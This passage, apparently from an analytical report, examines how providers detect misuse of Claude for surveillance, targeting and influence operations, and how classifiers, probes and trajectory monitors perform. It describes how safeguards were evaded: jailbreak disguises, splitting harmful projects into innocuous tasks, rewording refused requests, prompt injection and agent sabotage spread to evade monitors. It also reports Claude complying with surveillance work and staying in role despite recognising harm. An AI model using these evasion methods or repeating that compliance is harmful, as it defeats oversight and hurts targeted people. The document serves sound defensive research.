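Anthropic reports refusals in four of the eight cases. Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance tools. In the Uyghur case, Claude declined to help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale, but it scored the candidates. It also refused to produce a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but after further prompting it gave the same user the guidance on ten citizens. In another of the three Chinese operations, Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

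Claude resisted the Malaysian platform's developers when it recognised a dossier as material for political defamation and when their wording openly evoked a psychological operation. The developers negotiated milder wording and continued. Anthropic reports no refusal to build the constituency targeting, and none in the S2T, naval, electronic warfare or Malian cases.

Claude seems to have refused more readily when a request described the harm or asked for a harmful text than when it asked for a neutral-sounding score or program. The evidence is thin, since Anthropic does not publish a full list of requests and refusals, but a smaller example from the Central African Republic fits this pattern. The Russian-speaking manager of a propaganda operation there had Claude write criteria for rating radio staff, scored their articles against the criteria, and then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to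 dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the criteria gave weight to politics, the manager gave them neutral names and kept the scoring. Claude did refuse to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them.

Stricter refusals would stop some of this misuse, but they would also block the charity and the market researcher. A refusal may be more useful as evidence. A user who asks for help suppressing dissidents, is refused, and returns with a milder version has already revealed their purpose, but the provider can use this only if it connects the two requests.

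### What a ban stops

Anthropic banned the accounts in all eight cases, but the bans could not withdraw decisions that Claude had already supplied. The S2T platform sent Claude a request for every batch of posts, so closing the account stopped Claude's labelling immediately. The Iranian unit, however, presumably still had its 39 names, and the Chinese user still had the guidance on ten citizens. A watch list can stay useful for months, whereas fake accounts need a new decision about likes and comments for each post.

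Operators can also switch from Claude to another model. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic said the company had seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or enforcement created too much friction. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, sorted people about as well as Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but did worse than the best models at linking accounts when evidence was sparse. One of the Chinese bureaus had written a manual for its procedure, and its staff could probably use much of it with another model.

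A ban may not stop any of the decisions that decision software makes. The ban left Lakana 360 in place because even the language model that writes its dossiers runs on the intelligence service's own premises. The Chinese researcher had already connected the electronic warfare software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. The Malaysian operation also used a model to rewrite news articles, and the ban would have interrupted any of that work that relied on Claude. Anthropic does not say whether the voter-targeting code still runs.

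In another case in the report, freelancers in Russia used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones, including a small language model on board each drone. They designed the system to select targets, including people, and to order a detonation without human approval. Anthropic found that they had tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but does not report any use in combat. If such a drone flew, it could choose a target without contacting a provider, so closing a Claude account would not affect it.

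A ban deprives the operator of engineering help. The electronic warfare software went through 12 versions, and the Malian consultant relied mainly on Claude to build Lakana 360. Phone networks and social platforms change, so software that depends on them needs maintenance. The loss matters less if the operator has capable programmers or can get similar help from another model.

The provider therefore has the most influence over decision software while someone is building it, and it may also have better evidence then than later. A finished program can send a request for a ranking without including a reason, but its developer usually has to describe the data, the criteria and what the users want. In the Mali case, Anthropic could see the request to remove the warrant requirement during development, whereas a later search for a phone number would not have revealed it. But the provider has limited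 time to act, because once the program is finished, a ban can only withhold further help.

### Who counts as a misuser

Many of these operators worked for governments or hoped to sell to them, and governments have legitimate reasons to investigate people and rank military targets. Anthropic's main rule concerns what the user does, and bans non-consensual surveillance and profiling, and the use of Claude to violate civil liberties and human rights. In the S2T case, the company cited its ban on profiling, scoring and building dossiers on activists, journalists and dissidents. It treated the electronic warfare software as prohibited weapons development. For the Iranian units, it also cited its regional restrictions, which gave it a reason to ban the units whatever their purpose.

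The Malaysian platform broke the rules on deceptive campaigns, but an honest version of it might have been prohibited too. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a ban on uses that involve voter and campaign targeting, whether or not they are deceptive. The ban might have covered a candidate's staff choosing which voters to approach, though probably not a political scientist comparing constituencies.

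According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026, after these bans. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now prohibits tracking people's online activities, communications or associations without their consent. Users may not have Claude suggest whom to investigate or arrest, or score people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. The policy allows journalism and aggregated or anonymised analysis unless they serve a prohibited purpose. An employer may use Claude to rank job applicants if a qualified person reviews the ranking and the applicants know that AI was involved. A monitor that flagged every ranked list of people would therefore flag many uses that Anthropic permits.

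The policy also lets Anthropic agree different restrictions with some governments, according to their missions and legal powers. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions that allow selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive supported lawful foreign intelligence work but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

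The Iran war provides an uncomfortable comparison with GTG-30005. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the Maven Smart System, a US military system that includes Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One (2026) cautioned that Claude is only part of Maven, so it is unclear how much of the ranking Claude did. Both the US military and the Iran-linked operator wanted help choosing military targets. Anthropic banned the operator but had a contract with the military. That arrangement was ending by September, when Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on the military's move to other models.

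One defence of this difference is that courts and legislatures restrain democratic governments. In the Mali case, Anthropic could also cite Malian law, because the consultant had designed the platform to get around the requirement for a court order. But legality is not Anthropic's only test. Amodei objects to some surveillance of Americans that current US law permits, such as the government's warrantless purchase of detailed records of people's movements and web browsing. The company is making a political judgement about which uses of state power it will support. That may be unavoidable. Customers can read the general rules, but they cannot infer from them what a particular government's contract allows.

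Human approval does not solve the problem either. The Israeli military's Lavender and Gospel systems reportedly generate very large target lists that a human operator approves before a strike. Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of military robots, raised concerns about them to Scientific American, arguing that such systems essentially automate targeting even if they fall outside the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon. The same reasoning applies to a police officer who approves a model's watch list. The officer is responsible for the result, but the model has already chosen which names the officer sees.

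A provider can accept a ranked list of targets from one customer and ban another customer for the same kind of list. To apply such a rule, a monitor needs the customer's identity and the terms of their contract as well as the list.

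## Why classifiers that read one exchange miss this misuse

A monitor that reads a single exchange receives only the user's request, any system prompt, and the model's response. It usually has no information about who the customer is or what their contract allows. Providers use such monitors because they are fast enough to stop an answer before the user gets it, and they work well when the text itself is dangerous. But the text of a decision is often harmless, so it gives even an excellent classifier little evidence of misuse.

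### From a written policy to a blocked answer

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) built them starting from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Some rules describe what to block, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Others keep the classifiers from blocking all chemistry by describing what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry.

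A classifier learns only what its policy covers. Anthropic's policy for the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, excludes fraud and scams that don't involve malware. Separate classifiers block some of the topics this policy excludes.

Next, a helpful-only model wrote example questions and answers for each category. The team then produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and adding known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Contractors supplied more harmless text.

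Sharma and colleagues trained an input classifier and an output classifier on this material. The input classifier scores the request, and the output classifier updates its score of the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) the model writes. The output score estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop the model partway through.

The team chose the thresholds by testing many pairs, one threshold for each classifier, and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the false-positive rate in ordinary conversations of several turns could rise by at most half a percentage point.

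When a score passes its threshold, the system can block the request or cut off the answer. On Fable 5, a biology request that triggers the classifier goes to a less capable model instead. A provider can also let the answer through and have a person review the exchange later.

Classifiers that score the request and the answer separately can miss misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to a classifier that had not read the request. The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

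### Recall, false refusals and cost

The 2025 system blocked about 95% of the jailbreaks the team held back for testing, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An earlier prototype, tuned to be as hard to break as possible, refused about 44% of traffic.

The 2026 system uses much less compute. It checks every exchange with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to break this design and three others. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model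 would give.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last three vulnerability rates are each based on one to five discoveries, so they barely distinguish those designs. The improvements in computing and false refusals are much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing and an 87% fall in false refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt version of the older design in the table, refusals fell by only about a third.

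A probe has also worked well for detecting hacking. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in records of agents at work, while a language model that read the same records as text caught 72.7%. The team set both to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign records.

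Alfano and colleagues had a language model work through a fixed set of policy questions about each passage, and they labelled the passage only if every plausible line of reasoning led to the same verdict. The rest stayed unlabelled and did not count towards the 93.1%. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it removes ambiguous passages, which would probably include a neutral-looking choice of target.

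These figures all concern weapons or hacking, so none measures how often a classifier catches a request to choose which post a fake account should like.

### When the text is equally likely from either user

A classifier can separate abusive users from legitimate ones only if the two groups tend to send different texts. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of abuse after reading = odds of abuse before reading × likelihood ratio

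The likelihood ratio is the probability that an abuser would send a given text, divided by the probability that a legitimate user would send it.

In the constructed example, the garden shop and the mayor's contractor send the same request and get the same answer. Suppose one in 50 customers who run such a program controls fake citizens, so the odds of abuse are 1 to 49. Both kinds of customer are equally likely to send this text, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and reading the text leaves the odds at 1 to 49.

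A better classifier would not help. If abusers and legitimate users send the same mix of texts, every threshold flags the same share of both groups, so recall equals the false-positive rate. To catch 90% of the fake-citizen operations this way, a provider would have to flag 90% of the shops.

Real cases are seldom so extreme. The contractor's personas might mention the mayor only a little too often. If a contractor were three times as likely as a shop to send such a request, the odds that the sender is a contractor would rise to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. That would justify reviewing the account but not banning it. Weak evidence can build up over many requests, but only a monitor that retains information from earlier requests can combine it.

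Weapons chemistry is easier for a classifier to detect because the dangerous information has to appear somewhere in the exchange. Attackers can disguise it, but the disguise makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one method of disguise and 49% under another.

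The mayor's contractor probably loses nothing by leaving out the incriminating fact, because the model doesn't need to be told that a cheerful persona is fake in order to choose a like for it. Other operations have to explain more. If a persona must follow a complicated political line, the operator has to describe that line to the model, and a classifier can read the description too.

### Rare abuse and false flags

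Even when the texts do differ, abuse may be so rare that most flags are wrong. Suppose one account in 10,000 is abusive, and a classifier flags 90% of abusive accounts and 1% of legitimate ones. (These numbers are invented, and the true rate of abuse is unknown.) Among a million accounts, the classifier would flag 90 of the 100 abusive ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Fewer than 1% of those 10,089 flags would be correct.

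Bayes' rule gives the same result. A flag is strong evidence, because it is 90 times as likely for an abusive account as for a legitimate one, but it only raises the odds that an account is abusive from 1:9,999 to about 1:111.

Whether such a classifier is worth running depends on what the provider does with the flags. Banning every flagged account would remove 111 legitimate customers for each abuser. If an investigator instead spent ten minutes on each flag, finding 90 abusers would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 19 hours per abuser. That much time would be well spent on uncovering a national surveillance programme, but not on catching someone who sells a few hundred fake likes.

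Reducing false positives helps much more here than raising recall. Perfect recall would add only ten correct flags. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system refused, would cut false flags from 9,999 to about 500 and make 15% of all flags correct.

However, Anthropic's 0.05% false-positive rate applies to single queries, and an account sends many. The garden shop sends 60 requests a day. If each had an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, the shop would have a 59% chance of at least one in a month. But its requests closely resemble each other, so the errors would cluster, and some shops would be flagged constantly and others never. A provider that acts on accounts therefore has to measure false positives per account rather than rely on the published rates per query.

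Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because so many of their cases are abusive. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) makes this point about its own collection of about 6,200 transcripts. It reports recall at a false-positive rate below 10% instead of the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy that depends on the share of test cases that are harmful. This allows a fair comparison between monitors, but a 10% rate among the million accounts above would mean almost 100,000 false flags.

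### Three operations, read one exchange at a time

In the dating-app network (GTG-15001), the likelihood ratio for a single exchange was close to 1. No single exchange showed the deception or the charges, and many legitimate companion apps also ask a model to play an affectionate character. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages over two weeks in April 2026, in conversations with at least 25,000 people. The model supplied content rather than decisions in this case, but the monitoring problem is the same.

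The studio mixed the personas with real people whom it paid to make video calls, so that users would trust the app. Users bought coins to keep talking. The system prompt told personas never to reveal that they were automated, which might have raised suspicion, but a roleplay app whose users know the characters are automated could also tell them to stay in role. If a message is equally likely to appear in either kind of app, a classifier that reads messages one at a time can't tell the apps apart, even after reading two million of them.

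The procurement case (GTG-27006) is more mixed. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude look for suppliers and intermediaries, draft requests for quotes and prepare tender documents. The goods had both civilian and military uses, and the buyers were probably in the Russian government and defence industry. Anthropic describes each request as mundane, which seems right because purchasing departments routinely do this kind of work. Part of Claude's work was a targeting decision, because it helped choose which firms to approach.

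The same user also had Claude write a director briefings that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. A stateless classifier with a suitable policy could have flagged one of those briefings, but it would still have passed the same account's next request for a quote.

In the third case (GTG-30006), an Iranian actor used free accounts in 16 organisations to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards worked less well when the actor divided the project into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these tasks, so the size of the drop is unclear. It also does not distinguish requests Claude refused from those a classifier blocked.

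Pramod and colleagues call this a decomposition attack, in which the requests are enough to achieve the harmful goal only when combined. A classifier with a lower threshold could catch some of these requests, but it would also flag web developers building login pages for their employers.

### When one exchange is enough

Many operations are much easier to recognise than these three. The propagandist in Bangladesh (GTG-54006) ran a program named "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". An operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates (GTG-84002) reused a file of standing instructions across hundreds of Claude sessions, and the file described a coordinated campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. A Chinese contractor (GTG-14022) told Claude to act as a public opinion analyst serving the Chinese government, and had it score news and social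 media posts by political sensitivity.

Instructions in a system prompt normally accompany every request, so a classifier that reads the whole exchange has many chances to find them. Looking for them can also produce mostly correct flags even though abuse is rare. Suppose half of all abusers state their purpose this openly, and only one legitimate account in 100,000 contains anything similar. In the million accounts above, a classifier that looked only for such statements would flag 50 abusers and about ten legitimate customers. It would miss the other half of the abusers, but five in six of its flags would be correct.

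The real figures may be less favourable, because journalists and researchers also paste propaganda and surveillance manuals into models, and careless users are probably overrepresented in the published cases. The evidence is still worth using because it takes little effort to collect.

The model's own reasoning can also help detect misuse. In a small number of the dating-app exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. These exchanges must have contained some useful evidence, which is in slight tension with Anthropic's statement that the deception was invisible from inside. Perhaps Claude could tell that a vulnerable person was becoming attached to a machine, but not that the app had lied about it. A monitor that reads the reasoning as well as the answer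 could have passed these cases to a reviewer.

A single flag can also lead investigators to a much larger problem. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The classifier had judged only that request, but investigators followed it up and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers disguised access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Starting investigations is probably the best use of a classifier whose flags are often wrong, if the provider has enough investigators.

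### The limit in dual-use work

A classifier can sometimes understand a text and still be unable to tell whether to block it. Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission, using the same techniques as criminals. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy for Fable 5's cyber classifiers that the difference lies in who does the work and under what authorisation. Since the classifiers cannot establish either, Anthropic aims to block this work on Fable 5 for everyone until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

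Classifiers have the same difficulty in biology. Two of the biology cases in Anthropic's September report involved researchers using Claude for work that could lead to either medicines or harmful substances. The classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic intended, because it was meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work, and so cannot allow beneficial uses while blocking harmful ones. It now favours offering its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access programmes.

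Anthropic gave priority to preventing harm when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, the model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by its safeguards. The test's questions are harmless, so the drop gives some idea of how much a broad block hinders scientists and students.

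Some of that overblocking was avoidable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Most of the requests no longer sent there were probably ones that don't read like dangerous research, such as questions about symptoms or lab results. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Retraining can correct a classifier's misreadings, but it can't give the classifier information about the user that the text doesn't contain.

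A broad block on decisions would be far harder to impose than one on a subject like biology. Anthropic could block biology requests in Fable 5 and still have a product most of its customers wanted. Scheduling, sorting and ranking are part of almost everything businesses do with these models, so a provider that refused them all would have very little left to sell.

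## Monitors that read the whole sequence of actions

A trajectory monitor reads the whole record of an agent's work in order, so it can combine weak evidence from many steps. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check an invoice and an agent that pays it, with the right vendor and amount. No single message looks harmful, and a monitor can recognise the problem only by comparing the payment with the original request.

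Such a monitor might also catch people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks, as the Iranian actor did with phishing pages. The most relevant test is the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, which measures whether a monitor flags a harmful transcript and whether it does so at a useful moment.

### What a monitor sees, when it scores and how

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by its view, its cadence and its scoring function. The view is the part of the record the monitor receives, either the current message alone or the whole conversation so far. The cadence is when it gives a score, such as after every message or only after the agent's. The scoring function turns the view into a number. In the benchmark, this is usually a language model that writes two or three sentences of reasoning and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10. In a live system, a score that reached the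 threshold would stop the agent at that message.

A sequential monitor repeatedly scores a conversation as it grows. Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed one in 2025 for tasks that a user has split up. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and halts the conversation if that probability passes a threshold. Chen's team tried ten models and found that a small one could beat reasoning models at a fraction of the cost if it was given worked examples or told to reason step by step.

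That monitor is content-framed, meaning it rates what the requests amount to together. An action-framed monitor can read the same conversation, but it rates only the agent's current action and treats the rest as context.

### The harm window

Chen's team gave full credit for any flag at or before the request that made the harmful goal achievable, even on the first request. A monitor could therefore score well by flagging everyone from the start. Pramod and colleagues instead define a harm window, which runs from the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself until the agent carries out the overall goal. A flag before the window interrupts work that may still be innocent, and a flag after it is too late to prevent the harm.

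In one of their transcripts, an agent helps a user steal financial information from a fictional company. The transcript has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The user never states the whole plan and makes unrelated, harmless requests between the steps.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts a phishing email that poses as the IT department | Too early |
| 25 | Commits to sending the email to employees | Inside the window, which opens here |
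| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | Inside the window |
| 67 | Announces that it will send the stolen information to the attacker | Inside the window |
| 68 | Sends it | Inside the window, which closes here |
| 71 | Reports that the work is finished | Too late |

The best place for a flag is message 25, when the agent has committed to the attack but no employee has received anything. A flag at message 67 scores the same, although by then the agent has collected passwords and entered the portal. A flag at message 14 counts as too early because a draft harms nobody until someone sends it. That last rule is reasonable for deciding when to stop an agent, but a provider investigating its customers would surely want to know about the draft.

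The monitor's task is then to solve the following problem:

maximise P(first flag falls inside the window | harmful transcript)
subject to P(any flag | benign transcript) ≤ 0.10

### How the team built the benchmark

The benchmark's split-up tasks come from 582 harmful and 583 benign lists of requests that Chen's team had written. Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, wrote the agent's side of each conversation and invented the result of every tool call. The team also made a harder version of the 582 harmful transcripts by mixing in unrelated requests, as in the phishing example.

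Another 2,828 transcripts cover prompt injection, in which a third party hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, to get the agent to obey it as if it came from the user. Injection is an attack on the user rather than misuse by the user, so these results are only indirectly relevant to customers who abuse a model. The 947 transcripts in which the agent ignores the hidden instruction and finishes the user's task serve as benign controls.

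The remaining 1,644 transcripts are "refusal twins". Each matches a harmful transcript up to the point where the agent refuses to continue. They test whether a monitor responds to the agent's actions or merely to an alarming topic.

### Good detection, poor timing

The team tested 17 monitor configurations, made up of 14 sets of instructions for general-purpose models and three versions of ready-made safety classifiers. It compared them partly by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1.

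The table shows four of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4. "Extract-and-evaluate" uses one model call to pick suspicious quotations from the conversation and another to judge them without seeing the rest of the conversation. Recall and timing are percentages of harmful transcripts, with thresholds set to flag at most 10% of benign ones.

| Monitor | Split-up tasks: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Injection: AUC | First flag in window |
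|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only, action-framed | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Whole conversation, content-framed | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation, action-framed | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The content-framed monitor does little better than chance on injection because it reacts to the hidden instruction, which appears in every injection transcript, including those in which the agent ignores it. Asking the monitor what the agent did solves this problem and works almost as well on split-up tasks.

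Content framing does not have this weakness when customers misuse the model, however, because the user is then the source of the harm. The content-framed monitor also has the highest AUC and recall in the table. Action framing is the better choice if a provider wants one monitor for both threats or wants to stop an agent at the right step, but a provider that mainly wants to find abusive customers has less reason to prefer it.

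Every monitor was poor at locating harm in split-up tasks. Even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts, and nearly all the misplaced flags came too early. The team examined 21 of these early flags. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or looking for someone's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have opened sooner, and one was plainly a mistake. The low timing scores therefore partly reflect a strict definition of harm. Low scores would matter a lot to a company that wanted to interrupt agents automatically, but much less to an investigator who reads the flagged transcripts the next day.

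The monitors differed in a similar way on the refusal twins, in which the agent refused at the point where the harm would have begun. The content-framed monitor still flagged 82 to 99% of the twins on most models. It usually scored the refusal itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because declining to help with fraud confirms that the conversation is about fraud. Action-framed monitors rarely flagged the refusal, but on most models they had already flagged 28 to 48% of the twins for earlier messages. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, since the agent did no harm. Many of these flags would be correct in a search for abusive customers, because the user did ask for help with something harmful.

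A more serious weakness is that the timing figures in the table use the best threshold in hindsight, which a provider could not know in advance. When the team chose thresholds using separate benign transcripts, and repeated this 500 times, the action-framed monitor's share of well-timed flags fell from 43% to 26%. The monitor that read only the current message stayed at 33%, so reading the whole conversation no longer gave an advantage on this measure.

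A false-positive rate of 10% is also far too high for most providers. At a limit of 2%, the three main monitors, each tested on two threats on Gemma, had a usable threshold in only one of the six tests. In the other five, more than 2% of benign transcripts received the maximum score, so even the strictest threshold exceeded the limit. Chen's instructions with worked examples had the same problem, as between 10 and 31% of benign split-up tasks received the top score.

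### Summaries of summaries

All of these monitors judge one conversation at a time, but some misuse is visible only across many conversations, each of which may be only a few steps long. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains how Anthropic looks for such patterns when Claude operates a computer. In its example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

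In the first stage, a model reads one interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens that records the user's intent, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It writes a report that breaks down what the user has been doing, assesses the possible harms, and assigns a severity level.

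For a click farm, each of the first summaries might record only that Claude opened a page and clicked on an advertisement. The second model would see the same event hundreds of times, with no sign of testing. It would need the summaries because the original interactions would not all fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

The report cites representative interactions so that people can check it. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to show a violation, reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a precaution, because if the model's report about a user is wrong, the interactions it cites may be misleading too.

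Anthropic's staff compared first-stage summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine harm. But they judged completeness one interaction at a time. A detail such as a 37-minute delay before a like may matter only when it recurs across interactions, and the second model cannot recover it if the first leaves it out. The team also measured the precision and recall of the second-stage reports but did not publish the figures.

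The method can find harms that nobody has listed, because its instructions cover anything overtly harmful. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list of harms. Excluding known testers, the worst misuse of computer control that Sumers and colleagues had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Later that year, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) said the method could help spot automated influence operations. Anthropic had already used the method, along with other tools, against the influence-as-a-service business.

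Hierarchical summarization has had some testing outside Anthropic. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 52 malicious tasks on an isolated computer, such as disabling a firewall. Monitors caught 77% of the malicious tasks on average, and hierarchical summarization improved the result by up to 13%. The measure covers only malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Most of the agents finished within ten steps, so this is a weak test of a method meant to find patterns across hundreds of interactions.

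Context can matter a great deal even in a short task. In one of their examples, an agent copied a user's photographs into a folder for later theft. A monitor that was given only the commands classified them as harmless, while one that was also given the agent's account of its task identified the theft. A provider can use such an account only if the operator has described the job honestly to the agent.

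### The cost of reading everything

A monitor that reads only the current message reads each message once. A sequential monitor rereads the whole conversation every time it gives a score, so the number of tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. If every message in the phishing transcript had 200 tokens, reading the transcript once would take 14,400 tokens, and rereading it at every message would take about 526,000. Agents have the same problem. In the benchmark by Tian and colleagues, about 95% of the tokens the agents used were input, because each step repeated the full history.

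A provider can save money by running the monitor on a small model. Pramod and colleagues found that sequential monitors using a model with only 2 billion parameters reached an AUC of at least 0.90 on the main set of split-up tasks. Asking a monitor to reason at length was much less worthwhile. On Gemma, it multiplied the monitor's output by 49 to 80 and raised AUC by at most 0.036. On another model, Qwen3.6, it multiplied the output by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered AUC.

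Keeping only the most suspicious parts of a user's history also helps. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score each request and stored up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring ones. A model then judged those requests together. With a large model, AUC rose from 0.71 for requests judged individually to 0.86 for users judged on their stored requests. With a smaller, specially trained model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The method adds little computation, because each new request needs only one extra model call. But it depends on the classifier scoring some requests as more suspicious than others. If every request is to choose a reaction to a post, the 30 stored requests are little better than a random sample.

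What a monitor tracks may matter more than how much history it reads. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an AI agent spread sabotage over several changes to a program. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did substantially better than monitors that were given more of the history. The adversary in that experiment was the agent itself, so the result may not apply fully to misuse by human customers.

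Hierarchical summarization avoids the rereading. Suppose a user has 500 interactions of 20,000 tokens each. The first stage reads all 10 million tokens once, and if each summary has 300 tokens, the second stage reads only 150,000 more. But a capable model still has to read all of the user's traffic, which costs far more than running a probe. Anthropic says its classifiers must process trillions of tokens, and that it uses summarization for computer control and potentially harmful cyber work. Cost is probably one reason it doesn't summarize everything this way.

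Jiao and Anderson tried to reduce the computation needed for trajectory monitoring with a probe that reads a model's internal states after a single pass through the record. The probe generates no text, and it took 82% less time than Qwen3Guard, a widely used safety classifier. It was also much more accurate than existing classifiers on the kinds of data it was trained on, but this advantage did not generalize well to new data.

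### Carrying the results over to neutral decisions

The harm is much easier to see in the benchmark's split-up tasks than in the persona example. The monitor that read only the current message reached an AUC of 0.90, so individual messages often contained enough evidence to separate harmful transcripts from benign ones. By the end of the phishing transcript, the agent has collected other people's passwords and sent stolen information to an address containing the word "hacker". In the persona example, an agent may choose likes for a year without writing anything as plainly harmful.

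The way the team made the transcripts may have made detection even easier. Gemma was shown the harmful goal while it wrote the agent's replies, and it sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked. To check whether this helped the monitor, the team rewrote 50 transcripts without showing Gemma the goal. A sequential monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, so these early actions were probably not the main clue. However, the same model still invented every tool result, and real results may contain fewer hints.

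Another problem is that language models decided where each harm window opened. Claude Opus 5 labelled the transcripts, and when a model from another company relabelled 40 of them, the two chose the same message in only 27. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts. Pramod and colleagues had to leave these out when they calculated recall and timing, because a transcript without a harmful action has no window. But these may well be the transcripts most like the persona example.

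A harm window is hard to define for the mayor's contractor. If the residents are fake, the first like is already deceptive, so the window would open immediately. The goal is to make the mayor look popular, and no single like achieves that, so the window would have no obvious end. A monitor could satisfy this definition by flagging the first like, but it would then flag the garden shop too.

Xu gives a limit that applies to any monitor, however capable, that judges one record at a time. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of its recall and the share of legitimate cases it correctly passes. The limit is:

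balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

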